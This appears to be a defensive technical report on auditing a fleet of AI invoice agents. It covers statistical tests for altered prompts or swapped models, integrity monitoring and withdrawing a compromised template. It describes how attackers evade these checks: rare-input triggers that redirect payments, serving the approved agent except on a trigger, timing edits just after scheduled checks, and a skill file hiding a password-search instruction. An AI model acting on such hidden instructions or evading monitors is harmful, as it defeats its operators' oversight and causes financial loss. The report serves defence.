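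### Testing for a changed system prompt

In 2025, Levin and others published Prompt Detective, a test of whether an application uses a particular system prompt. They designed it for developers who suspect that someone has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used it to look for prompts that someone had changed. The test has five steps:

1. Ask both agents the same few questions, several times each.
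2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together.
3. Average each agent's embeddings and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. Shuffle the two agents' answers to each question, divide them into two new groups and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
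5. Conclude that the prompts differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one.

The shuffling stays within each question because answers to different questions differ anyway, which could hide the effect of the prompt.

Kröger and Barkett used five questions per experiment and tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Adding up their results across models gives these error counts:

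| Change to the system prompt | Changes missed | False alarms on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model a religious identity | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory, with an instruction not to mention it | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Added a conservative Christian viewpoint to Grok 4's published prompt | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test missed about 2% of the changes and raised a false alarm for about 3% of the unchanged prompts. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from repeated tests of only one altered version of the Grok prompt.

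These edits also changed the model's whole outlook, and the questions covered religion or politics, where the change would show. An edit to the invoice template could be much narrower. If someone adds a zero to the payment limit, the agent may answer five general questions about suppliers almost exactly as before. The auditor should therefore write questions that test each important instruction, such as what the agent would do with an invoice for €20,000.

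Prompt Detective can also be too sensitive. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt could produce a detectable shift. The invoice company might welcome an alarm about any edit, but a supplier probably doesn't care about a corrected spelling mistake. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a test for such cases. The user lists variations of a question that should make no important difference, and the test allows for the changes they cause in the responses.

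Another approach is to plant a marker in the prompt. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few specially chosen tokens (the units of text a model processes) that make the model give a recognisable answer to one secret question. If a competitor steals the prompt, the owner can ask the competitor's system that question and look for the answer. This would be a poor test for tampering because the marker is meant to survive edits. The contractor could add an instruction about bank details without changing the marker, and the model would still give the expected answer.

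### Testing for a different model

Much of the recent work on identifying the model behind an API builds on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. An answer from one and an answer from the other match at only 17. Before any scaling, the test statistic is:

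20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6

If the two sources had the same distribution, the result would be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers to see how often a result of 6 occurs by chance.

In the main experiment, the researchers collected an average of ten continuations from each source for each of 25 short Wikipedia passages. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks in their text. It detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

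The test could also detect retraining. After a Llama model was retrained with one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. This fits Zhou's replay results for retrained models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove that a provider swapped the model, since compressing it or changing its settings can also alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, but the researchers didn't share the work with any of the nine providers before publication.

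#### Hidden prompts and tool choices

A provider may add its own system prompt to a customer's requests, which can make the right model look like the wrong one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with and without an added system message. The table shows how many of the five each test mistook for a different model.

| Added message | Model equality testing | A test based on word ranks | AgentProv |
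|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AgentProv, the researchers' own test, compares models by the tools they choose rather than by the wording of their answers. It gives a model 20 tasks, 50 times each, for 1,000 requests in total, and measures how often the model picks each tool. Each task offers several tools that would work equally well, such as calendar tools with different names. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never classified a model as different when comparing it with itself.

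The first two columns show false alarms if the tester is checking only the model, but an auditor of the whole template would want to know about an added prompt. AgentProv's main strength is therefore a weakness for that auditor, because the contractor could rewrite the invoice agents' instructions without changing which calendar tool they prefer.

Testing both wording and tool choices can help narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If the wording has changed but the tool choices have not, a new prompt or setting is more likely than a new model. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on several of the nine third-party endpoints they examined. AgentProv accepted seven of the nine, and model equality testing accepted one. They could not confirm the explanation because nobody outside the providers knew what was running.

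Some providers report how many input tokens they processed. If a customer sends 40 tokens and the provider reports 65, the provider may have added text, such as a hidden prompt. This check is quick, but it relies on the provider's count.

#### Swapping the model for only some requests

A provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o mini with answers from GPT-4o, AgentProv stopped detecting the mixture once half the answers came from GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it failed even when only 40% came from the full model. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits what a provider can gain, but in the GPT-5.4 test, the cheaper model could handle 60% of requests without being detected.

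*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works with much smaller shares. The tester runs the advertised model on their own computer and calculates how surprising each answer from the API would be if that model had written it. A provider's settings can make all the answers more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

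In the tests, the highest count allowed was between five and eight out of 200, depending on the model and settings. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, though not all of them will look unusual. The test detected this substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the correct model, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

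In one experiment, though, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of 400 answers. The method also requires the model's weights, so the invoice company could not use it to check a closed model.

#### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest provider could learn to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which deals with services that pass requests on to a model, therefore analyses each question separately before combining the results. A few questions that the provider doesn't recognise can then still reveal that it has substituted a different model.

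Keeping some test questions secret also helps. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The copy passed AgentProv on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial API resellers, warns that even a pass obtained without cheating on model equality testing covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

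### AgentTrust and declared capabilities

A tester without a trusted copy can check whether an agent does only what its public description covers. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), published in August, describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool for this purpose. It reads an agent's description, such as an A2A Agent Card, and generates three kinds of request. For an agent that looks up current weather, they could be:

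- a request it should handle, such as the weather in Paris
- an unrelated request that it should refuse, such as scheduling a meeting
- a near miss, such as how much snow Boston had last winter, which is about weather but not current conditions

A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the tester can see the agent's tool calls, AgentTrust checks those too. Using a declared tool for a request the agent should have refused halves the score for that answer. Using an undeclared tool even once reduces the agent's entire score to zero.

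A customer who sees only the answers can run only the first of these checks. The agent could call an undeclared tool, then refuse the request and still score well. Red Hat describes this as the hardest violation to detect without records of tool calls.

An agent can keep to its declared capabilities even after someone has modified it. Suppose the invoice agents' card declares that they pay supplier invoices, and the contractor raises their payment limit from €8,000 to €80,000. They still pay invoices and refuse to schedule meetings, so AgentTrust could give them full marks. An unmodified agent can also fail, because the approved model may too readily answer requests just outside its declared capabilities. In that case the company needs a better template, since restoring the approved one would change nothing.

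The company could look for changes by running AgentTrust's questions on both an approved copy and the deployed agent, then comparing the results. If the deployed agent scored much lower, the company would have reason to investigate, but a matching score would be weak evidence that the payment limit was unchanged.

Red Hat's post gives no error rates. Red Hat acknowledges that the model judging the answers may share the agent's weaknesses, and that the tool tests only single exchanges. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to look for policy violations over longer conversations, but reports tests on only two environments and two families of models. It also cannot establish whether anyone has changed the agent, because it measures compliance.

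### How many probes a tester needs

Random probes (test messages) can miss rare misbehaviour, just as random replays can. If an altered agent misbehaves on one input in 1,000 and the tester always recognises it, the chance that 300 probes reveal it is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 probes.

| Share of inputs on which the agent misbehaves | Chance that 300 probes find it | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
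|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of test inputs needed is three divided by the share of inputs that produce bad answers. If the tester recognises only half of the bad answers, the number roughly doubles.

If the template was altered, all 200 invoice agents have the change, and the tester can split 3,000 probes among them, 15 to each. If the contractor altered only one agent and the tester doesn't know which, every agent needs 3,000 probes, or 600,000 in total.

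Choosing the probes carefully can avoid most of this work. A random sample of invoices may contain very few above the approval limit, but a single test invoice for €20,000 could show that the agent no longer asks a person to approve it. The tester should send invoices just below and just above the limit, and requests to change bank details, before trying random probes. These tests need an account that cannot send real money. Ideally the agent should be unable to tell that account from a real one, because an attacker could otherwise make it behave well only during tests.

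### False alarms across a fleet

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when a company tests many agents. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on 200 sound agents, will produce two false alarms per round on average. At the 5% level that Kröger and Barkett used, it will produce about ten.

Suppose one of the 200 has been altered and the test has a 77% chance of catching it. A round produces an average of 0.77 correct alarms and 1.99 false ones, so only about 28% of alarms are correct. The company should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of tampering.

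A tester could retest each flagged agent with new questions. If the two results are independent, this reduces false alarms to an average of 0.02 per round, but it also reduces the chance of catching the altered agent to 59%. Retesting helps less when the cause of a false alarm persists. If the model provider has changed a harmless setting, for example, the same agents may fail again, and all 200 could fail together.

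When the company suspects the template, it can combine the answers from all 200 agents into one test, which has one chance of a false alarm instead of 200. However, a single altered agent would contribute only 0.5% of the answers, and such a small share can easily go unnoticed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) replaced 1% of 22,000 texts from an older OpenAI model with texts from its successor. They tested whether the texts had become more or less predictable and found no difference, though the test did detect an increase in the successor's share from 1% to 5%.

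### Changes triggered by a rare input

An attacker can make a change that affects far fewer than one input in 1,000. Suppose an altered agent sends money to the wrong account only when an invoice contains a particular eight-letter code. There are about 209 billion such codes, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one.

Comparing more answers may not help either. If the altered agent's answers have the same distribution as the approved agent's until the code appears, the test raises an alarm no more often than it would for a sound agent. A pass therefore cannot rule out this kind of change, however many ordinary questions the tester asks.

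The attacker's imitation may be imperfect. An extra instruction in the prompt can slightly change answers unrelated to the trigger, as a single added space did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and retraining a model can also have side effects. A sensitive text comparison might detect these changes. But an attacker who controls the server can avoid them by running the approved agent for ordinary requests and switching to the altered one only when the trigger appears.

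These tests are much better at finding changes that affect many answers, such as a cheaper model or a rewritten prompt. They can also find a narrow change, as with the payment limit, if the tester knows what to check. They cost little and don't require the agent's owner to cooperate, so a supplier could reasonably use them to decide which customers to investigate further. The supplier would still need a signed report from the agent's machine or a phone call to the invoice company before paying a €6,000 refund.

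## Watching a running fleet and withdrawing a bad template

A launch check shows that an agent started with the approved configuration, but the configuration may change while the agent runs. Operators can change a running agent's tools and permissions. Agents write to their own memory and sometimes to the instruction files they load, and some plugins update in the background. None of these changes requires a restart, so the launch check doesn't run again.

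The invoice company therefore has to repeat the comparison while its agents work. It also needs a plan for withdrawing a template that turns out to be bad.

### A monitoring routine

A drift detector needs a baseline to compare against. AWS warns that approved settings kept only in a wiki or a web console don't provide one, and recommends defining the infrastructure in version-controlled files. Amazon's CloudFormation service can then report where the deployed resources differ from those files, and CloudTrail records who made each change.

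Such tools often don't cover prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions. AWS advises keeping these in a separate versioned store, restricting access to them and requiring approval for every change to the live service. A company that relied only on CloudFormation's drift detection could miss the change from "must" to "may" in the invoice prompt.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Its controls CM-3, on configuration changes, and SI-7, on software and information integrity, apply directly here, and both have numbered additions. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces the current wording in *Configuration Management (CM)* and *System and Information Integrity (SI)*.

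| Control | What it requires | In the invoice fleet |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | People review, approve and record changes | Two signers approve each template version |
| CM-3(7) | Someone reviews changes for unauthorised ones | An engineer matches every entry in the change log to an approval |
| SI-7 | Tools detect unauthorised changes | A program hashes each agent's components |
| SI-7(1) | Checks run at startup, at certain events or on a schedule | The program runs at launch, after each change and every hour |
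| SI-7(5) | A system responds automatically to a violation | The program suspends the agent |
| SI-7(7) | Detected changes go to the incident response team | Each mismatch opens a case with a named owner |

NIST's SI-7 control lets each organisation decide the most important details, including which files to check, how often to check them and what to do about a mismatch. An organisation could therefore satisfy the wording of SI-7 without hashing any prompts.

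The example triggers for SI-7(1) integrity checks also suit ordinary software better than agents. STIG Viewer's *Integrity Checks*, which reproduces NIST's discussion, lists restarts, shutdowns, newly identified threats and the installation of new software. The invoice company should add permission changes, new tools and writes to instruction files, because these can happen without a restart or an installation.

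NIST's suggested responses to an integrity violation include reversing the change, halting the system and raising an alert, according to STIG Viewer's *Automated Response to Integrity Violations*. AWS also favours automatic repair. But repair can destroy evidence if a program overwrites the altered prompt, because investigators lose the text that would have shown what the attacker wanted. The program should save a copy of the altered prompt first and still alert a person.

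FedRAMP requires regular integrity checks for its classes C and D, but automatic responses only for class D, the strictest. It doesn't require CM-3(7) for any class. A FedRAMP-approved cloud service may therefore detect an altered file and leave it running until somebody reads the alert.

The company should also test its alarm, since an absence of alerts could mean either that the fleet is sound or that the checking program is broken. Once a week, an engineer could make a harmless unapproved change to a test agent and confirm that an alert arrives.

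### What NIST offers for agents

There is no official guide yet to filling in these details for a fleet of agents. NIST is developing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of system. Its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed overlays, including one for multi-agent systems. (Since an executive order in September 2026, US federal agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence".) On 20 October 2026, the only draft outline on the page covered predictive AI.

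NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate agents that misbehave. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that use these agents.

The invoice company could use these practices to stop its agents, but an altered template would not count as a "control incident" under them. That term covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so a contractor rewriting the prompt would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion. He also points out that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and tokens through which a deployed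 agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters for the invoice fleet because its most dangerous access is a bank login.

NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. That is a good reason to automate at least the first steps of withdrawing a bad template.

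### How many agents to check

Suppose someone alters 10 of the 200 invoice agents one by one, and the company inspects 20 at random. It misses the problem only if all ten altered agents are among the 180 it skips:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The inspection therefore finds at least one altered agent 66% of the time. If someone has altered only one agent, the chance of finding it is 20/200, or 10%.

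| Altered agents | Chance that inspecting 20 finds one | Agents to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 9 |

Comparing digests takes a fraction of a second per agent, so the company should do it for all 200. Sampling is more useful for slow work, such as having a person read an agent's notes or send it test invoices.

Repeated random sampling is a slow way to find a single altered agent. If the company picks 20 of its 200 agents at random every hour, regardless of earlier picks, there is a 35% chance that it still hasn't inspected the altered one after ten hours. Inspecting the agents in order covers all 200 in that time. But an attacker who knows the order can alter an agent just after its inspection, so the company should shuffle the list before each cycle.

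### Comparing agents with a reference or with one another

If someone has altered the template and all 200 agents come from it, checking one agent against the reference value is enough to detect the change. The agent's prompt digest is e90b37c8, which doesn't match the reference value of 4fa2d6b1. Comparing the agents with one another wouldn't detect the change, because all 200 have the same altered prompt.

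Comparing agents with each other can even flag the wrong ones. Suppose the contractor alters the template at nine in the morning and gets past the launch check, and the company replaces ten agents an hour. At noon, 30 agents differ from the other 170, and a program that flags any agent that differs from the majority correctly flags the 30. After seven in the evening, most agents have the altered prompt, so the program flags the unaltered ones. By five the next morning, every agent has the altered prompt and the program flags none. If the company had compared its newest agent with the reference every hour, it would have found the change by ten on the first morning.

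AWS recommends regularly comparing snapshots of the development, testing and live environments, which can reveal drift that has built up over months. But if the company builds all three from the same altered template, the snapshots will match. The company also needs to compare them with an approved baseline, stored where the contractor cannot edit it.

Comparing agents with each other is useful even when no reference exists. If a remote tool's operator sends one description to agent 117 and a different one to the other 199, the company has reason to investigate, even if it approved neither.

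### How often to check

The time between checks limits how long a lasting change can go unnoticed. Suppose an edit reaches all 200 agents at once. If it happens at a random time, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the edit just after a check, so that it goes unnoticed for the whole interval. If the company suspends the agents 30 minutes after an alarm, they run with the edit for those 30 minutes too.

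| Time between checks | Average exposure in instance-hours | Worst exposure in instance-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| One hour | 200 | 300 |
| Five minutes | 108 | 117 |

Moving from daily to hourly checks reduces the average by more than 90%. Moving from hourly checks to checks every five minutes helps much less, because the 30-minute response accounts for 100 of the remaining 108 instance-hours. At that point, the company would gain more by automating the suspension than by checking more often.

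More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Checking 200 agents every five minutes means 57,600 comparisons a day. If one in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a half-finished update, engineers get about six false alarms a day. With hourly checks, they would get about one every two days.

A scheduled check can miss a brief change to a shared prompt. An hourly check has only a one in six chance of catching a change that lasts ten minutes. The company should therefore also run a check whenever someone changes the template store, and compare the store's log with the list of approvals, because the log entry for a change remains even after someone restores the text.

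Regular restarts provide some protection against changes that every check misses. Another NIST control, SI-14, describes components that start in a known state and shut down after use. If each invoice agent ran for four hours instead of 20, an unauthorised change to one agent's prompt would last at most four hours. Restarting does not help if the template is bad or the new agent inherits the old one's memory.

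### Accepting two versions during an update

Suppose the company introduces version 14 at 9 a.m. on Monday and replaces ten agents an hour. Both versions are legitimate until 5 a.m. on Tuesday, when the last version 13 agent finishes. A checking program that accepts only version 14 would raise 200 false alarms at the start, but one that accepts either version from any agent would miss some real problems.

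The program should look up which version each agent started with and require the agent to match it. An agent that started with version 14 and now matches version 13 has changed without approval, even though both versions are valid. Any agent that starts after nine should have version 14, and version 13 should stop being valid soon after five on Tuesday.

It should also compare root digests, because checking each component separately can let a mixture of versions pass. If version 14 changes the prompt, the tools and the guardrails, then accepting the old or new digest for each one allows eight combinations, only two of which people approved. One of the other six might pair a new prompt that no longer mentions duplicate invoices with old guardrails that don't check for them.

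When version 14 fixes a dangerous flaw, the company should skip the 20-hour overlap, take version 13 off the list at once, and restart its agents, even if that interrupts some work.

### Checking memory that is meant to change

Agent 117's memory stops matching its starting digest as soon as the agent saves a note. This is easier to manage if the company doesn't use memory to store anything that shouldn't change. The payment tool should take the approval limit from the signed configuration and bank details from the supplier database, so that a note cannot override either.

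Agents should save the remaining notes through a separate program that records the time, the agent and the source document. This program can also keep a running digest and update it with each note, as measured boot updates a register with each measurement. If the contractor edits a saved note directly, the stored notes will no longer match the latest digest, and he can't alter that digest because the company keeps it out of his reach.

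The running digest doesn't catch a false note that an agent saves in the normal way, so somebody still has to read the notes. But 200 agents that each save five notes a day produce 1,000 notes a day, and a random sample of 50 would miss a single false one 95% of the time. Reading every note that mentions a bank account, a limit or an approval, plus a small sample of the rest, would be better.

Recording each note's source helps with the clean-up. If an invoice turns out to contain a hidden instruction, the company can find and delete every note that came from it, along with any later notes based on those. Notes could also expire after 30 days unless a person renews them. The company should save a copy of the memory each night so it can restore an earlier state.

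### Withdrawing the template, step by step

Suppose version 14 contains a new release of the tax-checking skill. The signers read it but missed a hidden instruction to search the machine for passwords, much like the one in the campaign that Zenity found. Every digest matches, so neither the launch check nor the hourly check raises an alarm. At two on Monday afternoon, a security company publishes the digest of the bad skill file, and the invoice company finds it in the manifest for version 14. Fifty agents are running version 14, and the other 150 still have version 13.

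| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 14:03 | Stop all new agents |
| 14:08 | Block version 14's root digest |
| 14:12 | Suspend the 50 agents, cut their network access and have the bank freeze the shared login |
| 14:15–14:45 | Copy the evidence |
| 14:45–16:00 | Replace the bank login and every other exposed credential |
| 16:00–17:00 | Start clean agents, ten first and then 40 |
| From 17:00 | Review everything the 50 agents did |

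#### Stopping new agents and blocking the digest

Stopping new launches comes first because it is quick, is easy to reverse, and keeps the problem from growing while engineers find out which version is bad. In this fleet, it prevents one bad agent every six minutes. It would prevent far more in a fleet that starts hundreds of agents a minute.

On Microsoft's platform, an administrator can disable the blueprint, which blocks its existing agents and prevents it from creating more. A policy that blocks agent logins doesn't stop the blueprint from creating new agents, because Microsoft doesn't apply such policies when a blueprint gets a token to create them.

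Somebody will eventually lift the general stop, so the company next blocks the bad digest permanently. The block has to cover every launch program, including those in backup data centres, and every verifier that suppliers use. It should be in place before the company suspends the agents, because some platforms automatically replace an agent that stops. Without the block, a launch program that the general stop missed could replace the 50 suspended agents with 50 more bad ones. The company also blocks the skill file's digest, in case another template uses that file.

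#### Suspending agents and preserving evidence

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises making forensic copies before containing an incident. This is sensible when containment means resetting an agent's memory. But the invoice agents could send more money to a thief during the half hour that copying takes, so the company should pause them first. Pausing a program preserves its working memory, which shutting it down may erase.

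Freezing the bank login also prevents the 150 sound agents from paying anyone. They can continue to match invoices and prepare payments.

Engineers then copy the agents' loaded files, notes, model requests, answers and tool calls. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, so engineers can't count on recreating a lost answer by asking again. Hashing the copies lets investigators show later that nobody has changed them.

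#### Replacing credentials

The company copies the evidence before replacing any passwords or keys, because the evidence shows which ones the 50 machines held and because replacing them can end active sessions and alert the attacker. If someone is already using a stolen credential that the company cannot freeze, the company should cancel it immediately and accept the loss of some evidence.

The company replaces the bank login, the purchase-order login and the 50 agents' private keys. It also checks whether an attacker has added a credential. According to Datadog Security Labs, Microsoft's system logs the addition of a credential to a local blueprint as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management".

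All this has to happen before the rebuild. Otherwise, the company would give its new agents the stolen login, and the thief could keep using it. Microsoft likewise advises replacing a compromised agent's credentials before enabling it again, since enabling the agent restores its access.

#### Rebuilding

Two people sign the contents of version 13 again as version 15 so that the launch program will accept them. The company then creates new agents from version 15 instead of editing the 50 paused ones, because an engineer editing an altered agent repairs only the changes she finds, and a new agent starts without the old one's files. FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) has the same rule for cloud services, which should make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources wherever reasonable.

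The new agents' notes should come from the copy saved before nine that morning. The 150 agents on version 13 also need attention, because they may have read notes the bad agents wrote.

Before restarting, the company should confirm that its monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. The Vanguard USA reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* that the three agencies recommend similar checks. Ten agents restart first, and a person reviews every payment they make for half an hour before the other 40 start.

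#### Reviewing what the agents did

The full review comes last because it may take days, and suppliers need their money sooner. Recalling suspicious payments can't wait that long, so at 14:15 someone else starts asking the bank to recall them.

By the time the company suspended them, the 50 agents had run for about 135 instance-hours. At 12 invoices an hour each, they had handled around 1,620 invoices. Reviewers should start with large payments, changed bank details and invoices without a matching order. They also have to check any use of the bank login from outside the fleet since nine o'clock.

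An altered agent's own log may be false, so the reviewers should rely on records that the agent could not edit, such as the bank's. NIST's October 2026 design principles for agent identity include a tamper-evident record outside the agent's control, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The company also has to keep such records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. The TechRadar article lists delays of between 72 days and about four months before AI companies noticed, reported or confirmed incidents in 2026. Reviewers with only 30 days of logs would have had little to examine.

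### What restoring a file leaves untouched

Restoring an altered instruction file may not undo its effects on the agent. *When AI Agents Become the Supply Chain* (Abutbul, 2026) describes a demonstration of ClawSec, an open-source tool that detects changes to an agent's instruction files and restores the approved versions. The tool restored a file that a planted program had altered. But Abutbul, whose company makes the tool, warns that the agent may already have read the altered file, remembered it or acted on it. He recommends restarting sessions and reviewing what happened while the file was altered.

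| What remains | Example in the invoice fleet | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions | Agent 117 read the old text at ten and still follows it | A restart |
| Memory | A saved note says that a supplier has changed banks | Deletion of the note and any copies |
| Stolen credentials | The thief still has the bank login | A new login |
| Completed actions | A payment went to the wrong account | A recall request and a call to the supplier |
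| Copies elsewhere | A test server and a customer have the bad version | The bad digest, sent to everyone with a copy |

Copies also survive in backups. If the company backed up its template store on Monday at noon and restores that backup in March, version 14 comes back. The blocked digest should therefore stay on the list indefinitely.

### Halting at once or gradually

The invoice company can halt its agents immediately because a late payment usually costs little compared with a stolen one. Deciding whether to halt is harder for a service people depend on. Suppose 200 agents answer a gas company's emergency line, all of them come from an altered template, and engineers can replace 50 an hour.

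Replacing the 200 altered agents gradually takes four hours. An average of 100 altered agents are working during that time, which adds up to 400 instance-hours of altered service. If the company instead halts all 200 and rebuilds them at the same speed, callers lose 400 instance-hours of service. The better choice depends on whether an altered agent does more harm in an hour than a missing one.

The company should probably replace the altered agents gradually if they recommend a particular repair firm, but it should halt them at once and send the calls to staff if they tell callers to stay in a house that smells of gas. An immediate halt is much less disruptive when there are enough staff to take the most urgent calls.

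The company may not know at first what the alteration does, but it can remove the agents' most dangerous abilities while they continue to answer. It can also choose which agents to replace first. If only 40 of them can send out engineers, the company can replace those within 48 minutes. During a gradual replacement, the new agents should not read notes from the old ones.

These decisions are difficult to make well during an emergency. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, advises drawing up a decision tree beforehand that covers what a company can isolate without breaking its live service and the consequences of doing nothing. Microsoft also warns that disabling all agent identities in an organisation can lead teams to use accounts that are harder to monitor.
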